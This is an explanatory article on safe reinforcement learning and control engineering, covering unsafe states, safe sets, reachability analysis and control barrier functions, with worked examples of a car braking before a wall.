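# Safe reinforcement learning and controllers that must avoid unsafe states

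## What makes a controller unsafe?

Control engineering deals with machines that measure their own behaviour and correct it. Thermostats, aircraft autopilots and the programs that brake driverless cars are all controllers in this sense. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a controller by trial and error, guided by a numerical score for the results. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning combine the two fields and look for ways to learn controllers from data while keeping the machine out of states in which it would do harm. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, reported that the literature had grown from tens of publications to over a thousand in a few years.

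The idea of danger in safe reinforcement learning comes largely from control engineering. In that field, a controller is unsafe if it can drive a system into a dangerous state, or into a state from which nothing can prevent the system from reaching one.

### The feedback loop

A controller works in a loop. At each step it receives the state of the system, written x, which consists of the variables that suffice to predict how the system will behave, such as position and speed. It returns a control input u, a quantity that the machine can set at once within the limits of its motors or brakes. The system then passes to a new state x′, according to a rule that engineers call the dynamics:

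x′ = f(x, u, w)

The last symbol, w, is the disturbance, which stands for whatever the designer cannot predict. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) includes wind, motor wear and errors in the model. The controller is a rule π that maps the state to an input, u = π(x). Reinforcement learning researchers call it a policy. In practice, the controller often has only a noisy sensor reading. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) includes such readings in its general statement of the problem, though much of the theory assumes that the controller has the true state.

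The freedom a model gives the disturbance w determines what anyone can prove with it. Hsu and colleagues mention an extreme case, a model in which the next state equals the disturbance. Such a model fits every recorded history of every machine, so no observation could refute it, and for the same reason it cannot rule out any accident. Useful models bound w or give it a probability distribution.

Computers act in steps while physical systems move continuously, so a safety check at each step can miss what happens in between. A drone that flies at 20 m/s and runs its check ten times a second covers two metres between checks, enough to pass through a fence.

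### Thirty metres from a wall

The simplest safety requirement is that a system never enter a set of states called the failure set, F. For a drone, F might contain every state in which it touches an obstacle, and for a robotic prosthesis, every state in which it forces a joint past its range of motion. A controller can be unsafe even while the state is outside F, because it may have driven a car toward a wall so fast that the car can no longer stop in time.

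Suppose the car is p metres from the wall and moving towards it at v m/s, where v ≥ 0. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². The failure set contains the states with p < 0, in which the front of the car would be inside the wall. Under full braking, the car stops after v/5 seconds and travels v²/10 metres. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), it needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop.

Now suppose that the car is doing 20 m/s at 30 metres from the wall. It has not crashed, and the road up to the wall is clear, but a crash is already unavoidable. Even if the car brakes fully from this instant, it will hit the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. The mistake was not braking at 40 metres, where full braking would still have stopped the car in time. Instead, the car continued at constant speed for half a second, which brought it to 30 metres without breaking any rule of the form "do not touch the wall".

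An unsafe state is therefore usually defined as either a failure state or one from which no controller can guarantee avoiding failure. Roboticists call states of the second kind inevitable collision states or, collectively, the region of inevitable collision. The paper *Inevitable collision states* formally defines them as states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h with a large wall two metres ahead. With the brakes assumed above, it would need 77 metres to stop. The region grows with the square of the speed. For a system without momentum, which can stop instantly, the region shrinks to the obstacles themselves. This is the only case in which staying outside F is enough.

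The shape of the unsafe region can be hard to guess from the obstacles. LaValle describes a small aeroplane that enters a cave of winding corridors. If no manoeuvre can prevent a crash once the plane is inside, the whole interior of the cave is unsafe, and so is every state outside from which the plane cannot avoid entering. By contrast, a car with no reverse gear in a dead-end alley is stuck, but it can avoid a crash by stopping and staying there.

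Besides speed, Derajić (2026) considers the robot's orientation, the motion of other objects and the range of its sensors in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, and concludes that checking distances is not enough. In the dissertation's experiments on ground and flying robots, in simulation and on hardware, methods that took the dynamics into account avoided collisions better than purely geometric ones, especially when the planner looked only a short time ahead or the obstacles moved. The car example suggests why the short horizon matters. At 20 m/s, a planner that looks one second ahead checks only the next 20 metres, so it misses the wall at 30 metres.

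### Safe sets

Nobody can check an infinite future step by step. Engineers get round this by looking for a set of states, Ω, that the system never has to leave. Such a set is controlled invariant if some policy π satisfies

f(x, π(x), 0) ∈ Ω for every x in Ω.

The zero means that there is no disturbance. The robust version of the definition requires the same condition to hold for every disturbance w that the model allows. The condition covers a single step, but it extends to all later steps because the new state is also in Ω, so the condition applies again. If Ω also contains no states from F, it is a safe set.

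Controlled invariance requires only that some policy can keep the state in Ω. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) reserves the term forward invariance for the case where the installed policy does so. For the car, the states with p ≥ v²/10 leave enough room to stop. Full braking at the right moment keeps the car in this set, so the set is controlled invariant. A controller that always brakes fully at 20 metres, whatever the speed, keeps the car in the set only up to about 14 m/s. At 20 m/s, the car leaves the set at the 40-metre mark, before the controller brakes, so the controller is unsafe even though the car started in a state from which it could have stopped.

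The union of two safe sets is also safe, because the controller can use the policy for whichever set contains the current state. The union of all safe sets is the largest one, called the maximal safe set Ω*. It contains every state from which failure can be avoided, and all other states are unsafe.

For the car, Ω* is the set p ≥ v²/10. The spare distance is s = p − v²/10. While the car moves, p falls at the rate v, and braking at a m/s² makes the stopping distance v²/10 fall at the rate v·a/5. At full braking, a = 5, the two rates are equal, so s stays constant. Weaker braking shrinks s, and no input increases it. At rest the stopping distance is zero, so s equals p. A car with s ≥ 0 can therefore always stop in front of the wall by braking fully, but a car with s < 0 could come to rest only at a negative p, inside the wall.

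Smaller safe sets are easier to find but often useless. The set of all collision-free states at rest is safe because a robot that never moves hits nothing, but such a robot is of little use. In their review, Hsu and colleagues describe a milder case, in which early self-driving prototypes failed to find a safe gap in moderately busy motorway traffic and took the exit ramp instead. In the car example, a designer might allow only gentle braking at 2 m/s² for the passengers' comfort. The resulting safe set is p ≥ v²/4, which at 20 m/s requires 100 metres of clear road instead of 40. The difficulty is usually to find a safe set large enough for the machine to do its job. Methods for computing Ω*, or a large part of it, are a separate subject.

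### Safety and stability

Much of control theory concerns stability, which is easy to confuse with safety. An equilibrium, such as a drone's hovering point, is stable if a system that starts close to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if the system also converges to it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain how stability differs from safety using a distinction that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977 for the correctness of programs. Safety means that bad things do not happen, and liveness means that good things eventually happen. Convergence to an equilibrium is a liveness property, while remaining in an invariant set is a safety property. Ames and colleagues argue that control theory has given liveness far more attention than safety.

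Neither stability nor safety implies the other. Suppose a controller pulls a drone, like a damped spring, towards a point one metre from a wall. The drone starts four metres from that point, overshoots it by 30 per cent, or 1.2 metres, and hits the wall. The point is still asymptotically stable, because in the equations, which leave out the wall, the drone swings back and settles there. A drone that wanders around a large hall forever and turns round well before each wall is safe but not stable, because it never converges to anything.

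Tools for proving stability can also be used to prove safety. The standard way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that decreases along every path the system can take. The states below any given level therefore form an invariant set, and if that set avoids F, it is a safe set. Ames and colleagues point out that this condition is stricter than safety requires, because it makes every smaller level invariant too. A drone under such a controller could not drift away from its target to a higher level, even if the hall had plenty of room for it to do so safely.

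### What a guarantee covers

So far we have assumed that the brakes always work as specified. Now suppose that a wet road can reduce the available braking by w, where w is between 0 and 1 m/s². There are two ways to deal with this.

A worst-case, or robust, guarantee requires that the state stay out of F for every sequence of disturbances within the bound. The controller must then be designed for braking of only 4 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of v²/8. At 20 m/s, the car must start braking 50 metres from the wall, even on dry days. A probabilistic guarantee requires only that the chance of ever entering F be at most some small number δ. If the road is slippery in one approach out of 200 and the designer accepts δ = 1 per cent, the car may still start braking at 40 metres. It will hit the wall when the road is slippery, but the guarantee still holds because this happens in only 0.5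 per cent of approaches.

The period to which δ applies matters because some methods bound the probability of failure at each step rather than over the whole run. At ten steps a second, a one-in-a-million chance of failure per step gives about a 3.5 per cent chance of at least one failure in an hour and 97 per cent in a hundred hours, if the steps are independent.

Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable where uncertainty is high and the stakes are limited, as with a robot vacuum cleaner, but are wary of them for driving. Many dangerous events are rare because they are extreme, so a vehicle can fail every time in some unusual condition and still look safe in the statistics. Worst-case methods have drawbacks too. Brunke and colleagues note that planning for the worst usually leads to poor performance, and the assumed bound on the disturbance is an empirical claim that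 could be wrong. For a car, someone has to know that road conditions never reduce braking by more than 1 m/s². If ice leaves the car only 1 m/s² of braking, it needs 200 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and a proof that assumed 4 m/s² does not cover that case.

Brunke and colleagues rank safety requirements in three levels. Hard constraints are the strictest and must hold at every step. Constraints at the second level must hold with a given probability. Soft constraints are the weakest. The designer only encourages the controller to satisfy them, for instance with a penalty for violations or a budget that limits the expected total of violations. Much work in reinforcement learning uses soft constraints.

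A guarantee depends on the system's operational design domain, the set of conditions under which the system is designed, and required, to work safely. The term comes from automated driving, where, in a definition quoted by Hsu and colleagues, the domain may include "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions". For the car, the conditions would be that the road may be wet but not icy, the wall stands still and the brakes work. They would also have to cover sensor error. If the distance reading can be wrong by two metres, a worst-case design must assume that the wall is two metres nearer than it appears, so the 50 metres become 52.

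Hsu and colleagues use the idea to argue that a proof of safety establishes the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular class of failure. They are answering the common objection that engineers who seek proofs are chasing an impossible "absolute safety". Their description of what the proofs achieve seems right, but somebody must still find out whether the machine is inside its domain at a given time.

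### The same loop in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses different terms for the same loop. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward, which is a number the learning program receives at every step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, which already follows from the definition of a state. The terms correspond as follows.

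| Control engineering | Reinforcement learning | In the car example |
|---|---|---|
| State x | State | Distance and speed |
| Control input u | Action | Braking or accelerating |
| Dynamics f with random disturbance w | Transition probabilities | Motion of the car, including the effect of a wet road |
| Controller π | Policy π | Rule for when and how hard to brake |
| Cost, to be minimised | Reward, to be maximised | Minus one point per second of travel |
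| Total cost over a run | Return, with the sign reversed | Minus the duration of the trip |

The return is the sum of the rewards in a run, usually with less weight on later ones: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The aim is a policy with the highest expected return. (Researchers call the expected return from a state its value, which is not the safety value function introduced below.) The program typically begins with random actions and then shifts towards those that have brought high returns. Brunke and colleagues note that, to learn more about the system, the program has to try actions that look worse on current evidence, and some of these may be unsafe.

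A return is a sum over a whole run, while safety depends on the run's worst moment, so a policy can maximise return and still be unsafe. Suppose that each second of travel subtracts one point and a crash subtracts 1,000. A manoeuvre that saves two seconds but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash gains two points and loses one on average, so the optimal policy includes it. A larger crash penalty makes such manoeuvres worthwhile less often but does not rule them out. Discounting also reduces the penalty for crashes that happen later. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash 40 seconds away counts for less than 2% of its full penalty. A crash rarely becomes unavoidable that far ahead for a car, but it can for a heavy ship.

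### Where the view comes from

In the 1890s the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to use the energy-like functions described above to establish stability without solving the equations of motion. In 1942 Mitio Nagumo, in Osaka, proved a comparable theorem for sets. *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (2020) states the theorem informally as the claim that no path leaves a closed set if and only if, at every point of the boundary, the motion points into the set or along its edge. The car under full braking at p = v²/10 moves along the edge.

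*Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) makes Nagumo's German paper available in English. Nagumo used separate terms for a set in which at least one solution stays for a while and a set that no solution leaves. Both were necessary because the equations can have several solutions from one starting point. This resembles the later distinction between what some controller can achieve and what a system is certain to do. Other mathematicians rediscovered the theorem around 1970, and according to Ames and colleagues, researchers who wanted to verify computer-controlled systems seem to have rediscovered it again in the 2000s.

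Viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed from the 1970s on, added a control input to Nagumo's equations. The viability kernel, another name for the maximal safe set, contains every starting state from which at least one course of action keeps the system within its constraints forever.

The worst-case view comes from military research at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, where Rufus Isaacs studied games of pursuit, such as one in which a fast but clumsy car chases a slow but nimble pedestrian. In safety analysis, the controller is the evader and the disturbance is a pursuer that tries to force the system into F. Isaacs also saw that a game with a yes-or-no outcome (a "game of kind") can be replaced by one with a numerical outcome (a "game of degree"). The question of whether the pursuer catches the evader then becomes how close the pursuer can get. Hsu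 and colleagues stress that the best strategies for the numerical game are also best for the original. For the car on a dry road, the number is the distance left at the closest point if the car brakes as hard as it can. At 20 m/s, it is 10 metres if the car starts braking from 50 metres away, and minus 10 metres if it starts from 30 metres away. Control engineers call this number the safety value function, V, and the states where it is not negative make up Ω*.

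## How do engineers prove that a system will stay out of danger?

A safety proof has to cover every starting state in a set and every disturbance that the model allows, while simulations cover only the runs that somebody tried. Engineers produce these proofs in two ways. Some compute the maximal safe set Ω*, which shows for every state whether the system can be kept safe from there, but this takes too much computation when the state has more than a handful of variables. Others accept a smaller safe set and look for a certificate, a function whose checked properties prove that the system never leaves that set. Certificates can be used for much larger systems, but there is no general method for finding them at that scale.

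### Working backwards from failure

Ω* follows from the safety value function V, the smallest margin that the system reaches under the safest control. The calculation starts with a margin function g, which is negative in the failure set F and non-negative everywhere else. For the car, g is the distance p to the wall. V then satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u, min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

The smallest margin occurs either now or later, so V(x) is the smaller of the current margin g(x) and the value of the next state f(x, u, w). The next state is calculated with the controller's best input u and the worst possible disturbance w.

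Because V appears on both sides, engineers solve the equation by repetition. They start with V = g, put that into the right-hand side, and put the result back in. After k rounds, the function gives the smallest margin over the next k steps. According to Hsu and colleagues, the values typically stop changing after finitely many rounds. The states with V ≥ 0 then make up Ω*, and the best input at each state gives a policy that keeps the system there.

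A toy version of the car is small enough to solve by hand. Its speed v is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step, and its distance p is a whole number of cells. At each step the controller changes the speed by at most 1, and then the car moves at its new speed. There is no disturbance, and the car fails if p drops below 0.

Round one finds the states from which the car hits the wall in one step even under the hardest braking. A car at speed 3 can slow only to 2, so it moves at least two cells and crashes if it has fewer than two free cells ahead. A car at speed 2 moves at least one cell and crashes if it has none. Written as (v, p), where v is speed and p is the number of free cells before the wall, these states are (3,0), (3,1) and (2,0). Round two finds the states from which every choice leads to a crash or to one of these three. It adds (3,2), because braking leads to (2,0) and any higher speed leads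 to a crash. Round three adds nothing. From (3,3), for example, the car can brake to (2,1), then to (1,0), and then stop just before the wall.

The finished value function looks like this for the first few distances:

| Distance p | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

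The four negative entries are the doomed states. The other entries show how close the car will come to the wall. For example, a car at speed 3 and distance 4 can stop with one cell to spare.

Stopping the calculation too early is dangerous because a finite horizon gives a safe set that is too large. After round one, (3,2) still counted as safe because a car there survives one more step. Derajić notes that, for a fixed failure set, the computed safe set approaches Ω* only as the horizon grows.

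### A game against the disturbance

Now suppose the road is slippery, and the toy car may slide one extra cell in any step where it is still moving after changing speed. From speed 3, full braking takes the car up to three cells in the first step and two in the second, so it needs five cells to stop instead of three. From speed 2, it needs two instead of one. The number of doomed states rises from four to seven.

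The term "min over w" in the recursion produces this result. It represents the pursuer in Isaacs's game, an imaginary opponent who picks w to make the margin as small as possible. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart, with one as the controller and the other as the opponent. If the first aircraft can stay safe against the worst thing the second might do, it can also stay safe against anything else the second does, so the analysis holds even if the second pilot is not hostile.

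The result depends on who moves first. Suppose a cyclist must pass a pedestrian on the left or the right, and the pedestrian may step to either side. If the cyclist has to commit first, the pedestrian can always block the way, but if the pedestrian does, the cyclist can always get past. In the recursion, the opponent moves after seeing the controller's input u, which gives the more cautious answer. Bansal and colleagues explain that this order suits wind or motor faults, even though they do not react to anybody, because a guarantee has to cover the worst disturbance that could occur for the input the controller chose. However, the opponent does not know the controller's future inputs.

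For systems that move continuously, the recursion becomes a differential equation:

0 = min{ g − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) }

Here f is the rate at which the state changes, ∇V is the gradient of V (its slope in each state variable), and their product is the rate at which V changes because the system moves. Equations of this type are named after William Hamilton, Carl Jacobi and Rufus Isaacs, and the method is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Engineers call the states with negative V the backward reachable tube of the failure set.

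For the full-size car on a dry road, the spare distance p − v²/10 solves the equation. When the car brakes at a m/s², the spare distance changes at the rate −v + va/5. Full braking is the best input, and it makes this rate zero. The difference g − V = v²/10 is also never negative, so the spare distance is the car's safety value function.

### The curse of dimensionality

For most systems, no one can write the value function as a formula, so engineers usually divide the state space into a grid and store one value per cell, as in the toy example. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the car's two variables need 10⁴ cells, six variables need 10¹², and ten need 10²⁰. At four bytes per cell, the table takes 4 terabytes for six variables and 400 million terabytes for ten. A drone's position, velocity, orientation and rates of rotation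 make twelve variables.

Engineers call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables, while *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) describes grids as practically intractable beyond five.

Faster hardware has made small problems much quicker to solve but has not raised that limit much. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a standard pursuit problem with three variables in 9 milliseconds on a single workstation graphics card. Earlier robotics projects typically spent minutes or hours on each problem and stored the result for later use. A robot that can repeat the calculation many times a second can update its safe set when the wind changes or a new obstacle appears. They also solved a four-variable problem in 16 milliseconds,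 but with only 31 grid points per variable. With 51 points it took 222 milliseconds, nearly seven times the 33 milliseconds available to a robot that updates its controls 30 times a second. For problems with more than four variables, they recommend other methods.

A grid also introduces numerical error. On the three-variable problem, Weekly and Bayen's program and an established one disagreed about only four of some 11,200 unsafe cells. On the four-variable problem, Weekly and Bayen's program produced an unsafe region about 7 per cent smaller than the established program's with default settings. The two programs treated the edges of the grid differently and smoothed the values by different amounts, and the gap fell below 1 per cent once these settings matched. Underestimating the unsafe region is the dangerous kind of error, because it labels some unsafe states as safe. Anyone who relies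 on such a table as a proof needs a margin to cover the error.

Some systems have a structure that makes the large grid unnecessary. Bansal and colleagues describe a method that splits a model into smaller subsystems, computes a safe set for each and combines the results, in some cases without losing accuracy. They report results for drone models with six and ten variables. If a ten-variable model splits into groups of four, four and two, 100 points per variable means about 200 million cells instead of 10²⁰. Where the groups affect one another too strongly, engineers can treat the variables of one group as a disturbance acting on another. The calculation then assumes worse behaviour than can occur, so the safe set is smaller but still valid. For linear systems, a formula due to Eberhard Hopf gives V at a single state by optimisation, without a grid.

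### Checking only the boundary

A certificate makes the grid unnecessary because a system that moves continuously cannot leave a set without crossing its boundary. Engineers therefore only need to know which way the system moves at the boundary.

Let h be a function that is non-negative exactly on the set, with h = 0 on the boundary. Nagumo's theorem of 1942 then says that the system stays in the set if and only if dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. For the car, h = p − v²/10. Under full braking, dh/dt = −v + v = 0, so the condition holds everywhere on the boundary. This proves, without a grid or simulation, that a fully braking car that starts with enough room never reaches the wall. For a system with ten variables, the condition is still a single inequality, but engineers have to check it over the whole boundary.

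One easily overlooked condition of the theorem, which Ames and colleagues point out, is that the gradient of h must not vanish on the boundary. Suppose the collision-free states are described by h = p³ instead of h = p. For a car that rolls towards the wall at constant speed v, dh/dt = −3p²v, which is zero at p = 0, so the inequality holds there even though the car drives into the wall.

The equations of motion must also have only one solution from each starting point. Suppose the distance obeys dp/dt = −√|p|. At p = 0 the rate is zero, so the boundary condition holds. A car that starts at p = 0 may stay there forever, but p = −t²/4 also solves the equation, and in that solution the car enters the wall. The tangency condition in Nagumo's paper, as translated by Menner and Lavretsky, guarantees only that at least one solution stays in the set. To rule out solutions that leave, Nagumo also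 required that the rates of change at a point just outside the set and at the nearest point of the set differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two points. The square root breaks this limit because its slope at zero is infinite. Most later work assumes such a limit from the start, though *Characterizing Safety* (2019) describes extensions that relax it or that allow boundaries with corners.

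### From Lyapunov functions to barrier certificates

Nagumo's condition applies only at the boundary of the safe set, so it doesn't constrain a controller until the system reaches that boundary. Engineers have therefore looked for conditions that apply throughout the set, and they took the first one from stability theory.

The controller in the previous section pulls the drone like a damped spring towards a target one metre from a wall. The drone's energy of motion plus the energy stored in the imaginary spring never increases, so this total is a Lyapunov function. To reach the wall, the drone would need at least the energy of a spring stretched by one metre. Any start with less energy is therefore safe, including every start at rest less than a metre from the target. The proof is short but conservative, because the drone overshoots by only 30 per cent and can start at rest up to 3.3 metres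 from the target on the open side without hitting the wall.

Barrier certificates, which researchers introduced in the 2000s, drop the idea of a target. They were meant for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a car with an automatic gearbox. A barrier certificate is a function B that meets three requirements:

- B ≤ 0 at every allowed starting state
- B > 0 at every failure state
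- dB/dt ≤ 0 along every path

Engineers can prove that a system is safe by finding a function, called a barrier certificate, that is positive in every unsafe state, starts at or below zero, and never rises as the system runs. Such a function can never become positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For a car braking fully at 5 m/s² towards a wall, with speed v and distance p from the wall, B = v²/10 − p is a barrier certificate. B is positive inside the wall, where p is negative. If the car starts at least 50 metres away at no more than 20 m/s, B starts at −10 or lower. Under full braking dB/dt = 0, so B stays negative and the car never hits the wall.

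This certificate applies to a controller that already exists. Designers who had yet to choose a controller first adapted the idea by requiring that some input keep h = −B from falling. For the car, this means −v + va/5 ≥ 0, so it must brake at 5 m/s² whenever it is moving. A driver going 20 m/s would have to brake fully at once, even half a kilometre from the wall.

### Control barrier functions

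The version that engineers use today lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. A function h is a control barrier function if at every state in the safe set some input u achieves

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the set h is large, so the controller has plenty of freedom. At the boundary the right-hand side is zero and the condition turns into Nagumo's.

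The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with a constant γ. With γ = 1 per second, the car must satisfy −v + va/5 ≥ −h, which means braking at a rate of at least 5(1 − h/v). At 20 m/s and a distance of 60 metres, h is 20 and the car may keep its speed. At 50 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres it must brake fully. With γ = 2 it could still keep its speed at 50 metres but would have to brake more abruptly afterwards. In both cases h cannot fall faster than an exponential curve that approaches zero without reaching it. The car can always satisfy the condition while h ≥ 0, because it can brake fully at every state and full braking gives dh/dt = 0.

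Ames and colleagues show that if any controller can keep the system in a closed and bounded set, and the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, then h satisfies the relaxed condition on that set for some α. They also note that if noise pushes the state slightly outside the set, h becomes negative and the condition requires dh/dt to be positive, so the controller drives the state back.

The car shows a limit to that benefit. At 20 m/s and 38 metres, h = −2, and no amount of braking can raise it. No system that leaves Ω* can return without failing, because a state that could do so would already belong to Ω*. Recovery requires a smaller set, such as p ≥ v²/4 from the previous section, which allows for gentle braking at 2 m/s². A car at 20 m/s and 80 metres is 20 metres outside this set, but full braking brings it back in.

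Computers that act in steps need a slightly different condition. Schoellig and colleagues require that h fall by at most α(h) from one step to the next, where α(h) may not exceed h, so h can never jump below zero. Suppose the toy car is at speed 3 and distance 7, h is its value function, and h may fall by at most half in each step. Here h is 4, so it must be at least 2 after the next step. Keeping the speed would reduce h to 1, which would violate the condition, but slowing to speed 2 leaves h at 4.

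The condition restricts the input directly, so a program can enforce it while the machine is running, and many safety filters do so.

### Why barrier functions are hard to find

The car's barrier function came from its stopping distance. Someone who did not know the stopping-distance formula might try simpler candidates, and the table shows how these would perform at speeds up to 20 m/s. The third column gives the braking needed to keep h from falling at the boundary.

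| Candidate h | dh/dt when braking at a | Braking required at the boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | −v | No braking is enough | Fails |
| p − 2v | −v + 2a | v/2, up to 10 m/s² | Fails above 10 m/s |
| p − 4v | −v + 4a | v/4, up to 5 m/s² | Valid, but needs 80 metres at 20 m/s |
| p − v²/10 | −v + va/5 | 5 m/s² | Valid, needs 40 metres at 20 m/s |

The first candidate, h = p, comes directly from the requirement that p ≥ 0. It fails because the brakes do not appear in dh/dt. They affect the speed directly but the distance only through the speed, so they first appear in the second derivative of p. Engineers say that such a constraint has relative degree two. Ames and colleagues note that most safety constraints in robotics have a relative degree above one. Nearly every position limit on a machine driven by forces has this property.

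One remedy is to constrain a combination of the distance and its rate of change. If kp − v stays non-negative for some constant k, then p cannot fall faster than an exponential curve and never becomes negative. The brakes do appear in the derivative of kp − v, so the controller can enforce this constraint. Dividing by k gives h = p − v/k, which is the second candidate for k = 0.5 and the third for k = 0.25. Ames and colleagues extend the method to any relative degree and apply it, in simulation, to a two-legged robot that must place its feet on stepping stones. They also keep a small robot behind another one with a function of the form "distance minus a fixed time multiplied by speed", which drivers know as the two-second rule.

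For the car and the wall, the two-second rule fails because the brakes are too weak. At 20 m/s and 40 metres, h = p − 2v is zero, and the car would have to brake at 10 m/s² to remain in the set. Full braking at 5 m/s² still stops it just in time, so the state is safe, but the set is not safe because the car has to leave it to stop. A set can be unsafe even if the system can avoid danger from every state in it, so checking the states one at a time would not reveal the mistake.

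Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) describe the general form of this problem in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*. If a barrier function is designed without regard to the input limits, the controller can reach a state where no input satisfies the condition. Barrier functions designed by hand often meet the limits only by requiring a wider margin than necessary, as the third candidate does. It requires twice the necessary distance at 20 m/s, and at 10 m/s it requires 40 metres where 10 would be enough. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) handles input limits by constructing further sets from the original one and keeping only the states that belong to all of them.

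When a machine has several inputs, the condition may constrain some of them but fail to constrain another at states where that input has no effect on dh/dt. *Addressing Relative Degree Issues in Control Barrier Function Synthesis* (2025) proposes designing the gradient of h first, so that every input affects dh/dt, and then deriving h from it.

Several methods reduce the guesswork. One starts from an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve. Ames and colleagues define h(x) as the smallest safety margin the system would reach if it carried out this manoeuvre from state x. Under mild conditions this is a valid barrier function, and the manoeuvre stays within the machine's limits by construction. A better manoeuvre gives a larger safe set. For the car, braking at 2 m/s² gives h(x) = p − v²/4, while braking at 5 m/s² gives h(x) = p − v²/10.

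A computer can often evaluate such a function by simulating the manoeuvre over a limited time. Gurriet (2020), in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, develops this approach for a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, an industrial robot arm, a drone and a leg exoskeleton. Gurriet also stresses that a proof is about a model, and that its guarantee applies to the real machine only if the two correspond in specified ways. In experiments with a simple vehicle and a precomputed safe set, Gurriet varied the vehicle's mass and the frequency of the control loop to find out when the vehicle stayed safe.

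Another method searches for a barrier function among polynomials, using the fact that a sum of squares is never negative. For the car, p − h is the square v²/10, so h is never larger than p, and h ≥ 0 guarantees that the car has not hit the wall. Software can look for similar decompositions in much more complicated cases. Standard solvers cannot handle the full problem because the unknown barrier function is multiplied by other unknown polynomials. Engineers therefore fix the barrier function and solve for the other polynomials, then fix those and solve for the barrier function, and repeat. Ames and colleagues cite barrier functions for lane keeping and cruise control that researchers found this way.

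Checking a candidate certificate is usually easier than finding one. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) uses a solver called dReal, which searches for a state that violates the required inequalities. If the solver rules out every such state, the candidate is a valid certificate. Limits on the inputs made the check slower because they added variables to the search. With a reliable checker, engineers can make use of guesses from any source. For *BarrierBench* (2025), researchers asked language models to propose a barrier certificate and a matching controller, with a number for every coefficient and control limits that real actuators could meet.

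### Value functions as barrier functions

For the car, p − v²/10 is both the safety value function and a control barrier function. Choi and colleagues explain this match by showing that V never falls under the best input, while the barrier condition allows it to fall a little. V therefore satisfies the condition for every choice of α wherever it has a gradient inside Ω*. If V is differentiable, it is a valid barrier function for Ω*, and no other barrier function can certify a larger set.

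Many value functions are not differentiable everywhere. When a car approaches a tree that it can pass on either side, its safety margin depends on the better of the two manoeuvres, so V has a crease where left and right are equally good. The differential equation still determines V through a type of solution that allows creases, called the viscosity solution. But a controller that relies on the gradient has none to use at the crease. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) concludes that value functions with creases are not, strictly speaking, control barrier functions.

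V is also a poor guide for a controller to follow all the time, because the safest policy for the car is to brake fully whenever it moves. Engineers often avoid this by applying the safe policy only when V is close to zero, but the sudden switching can make a machine jerk back and forth at the edge of the safe set.

Choi and colleagues therefore changed the quantity the game is about. In their control barrier-value function, a margin that the system will reach s seconds from now counts e^(γs) times as much as the same margin now. With γ = 0.5, passing one metre from an obstacle in three seconds counts as about 4.5 metres. This weight is always positive, so it never changes a margin's sign, and the safe set stays the same. The differential equation gains a term γB, where B is the new function. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) explains that this term supplies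 a barrier-style condition, which lets the controller approach the boundary gradually. The calculation includes the limits on the input, so at every state in the safe set at least one permitted input satisfies the condition. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) adds that the function is a valid barrier function almost everywhere, with exceptions at the creases.

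Computing it still requires a grid, so the same limit of about six variables applies. For larger systems, researchers train neural networks to approximate V or h, but must then prove separately that the approximation is safe.

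## What changes when a controller is learned from data?

Every proof so far has assumed that we know the dynamics f and a bound on the disturbance w. For many machines, engineers know both only roughly. Equations poorly capture how a walking robot's feet stick and slip, or how an object deforms in a gripper. Reinforcement learning can train a controller without these equations, but the proofs still require f and the bound on w.

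### With and without a model

Model predictive control is a common way to use a model. At each step, a program searches for the inputs that minimise an objective function over the next few seconds while respecting the constraints. It applies the first input, then searches again. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this method can guarantee that the constraints hold, but only for a particular model.

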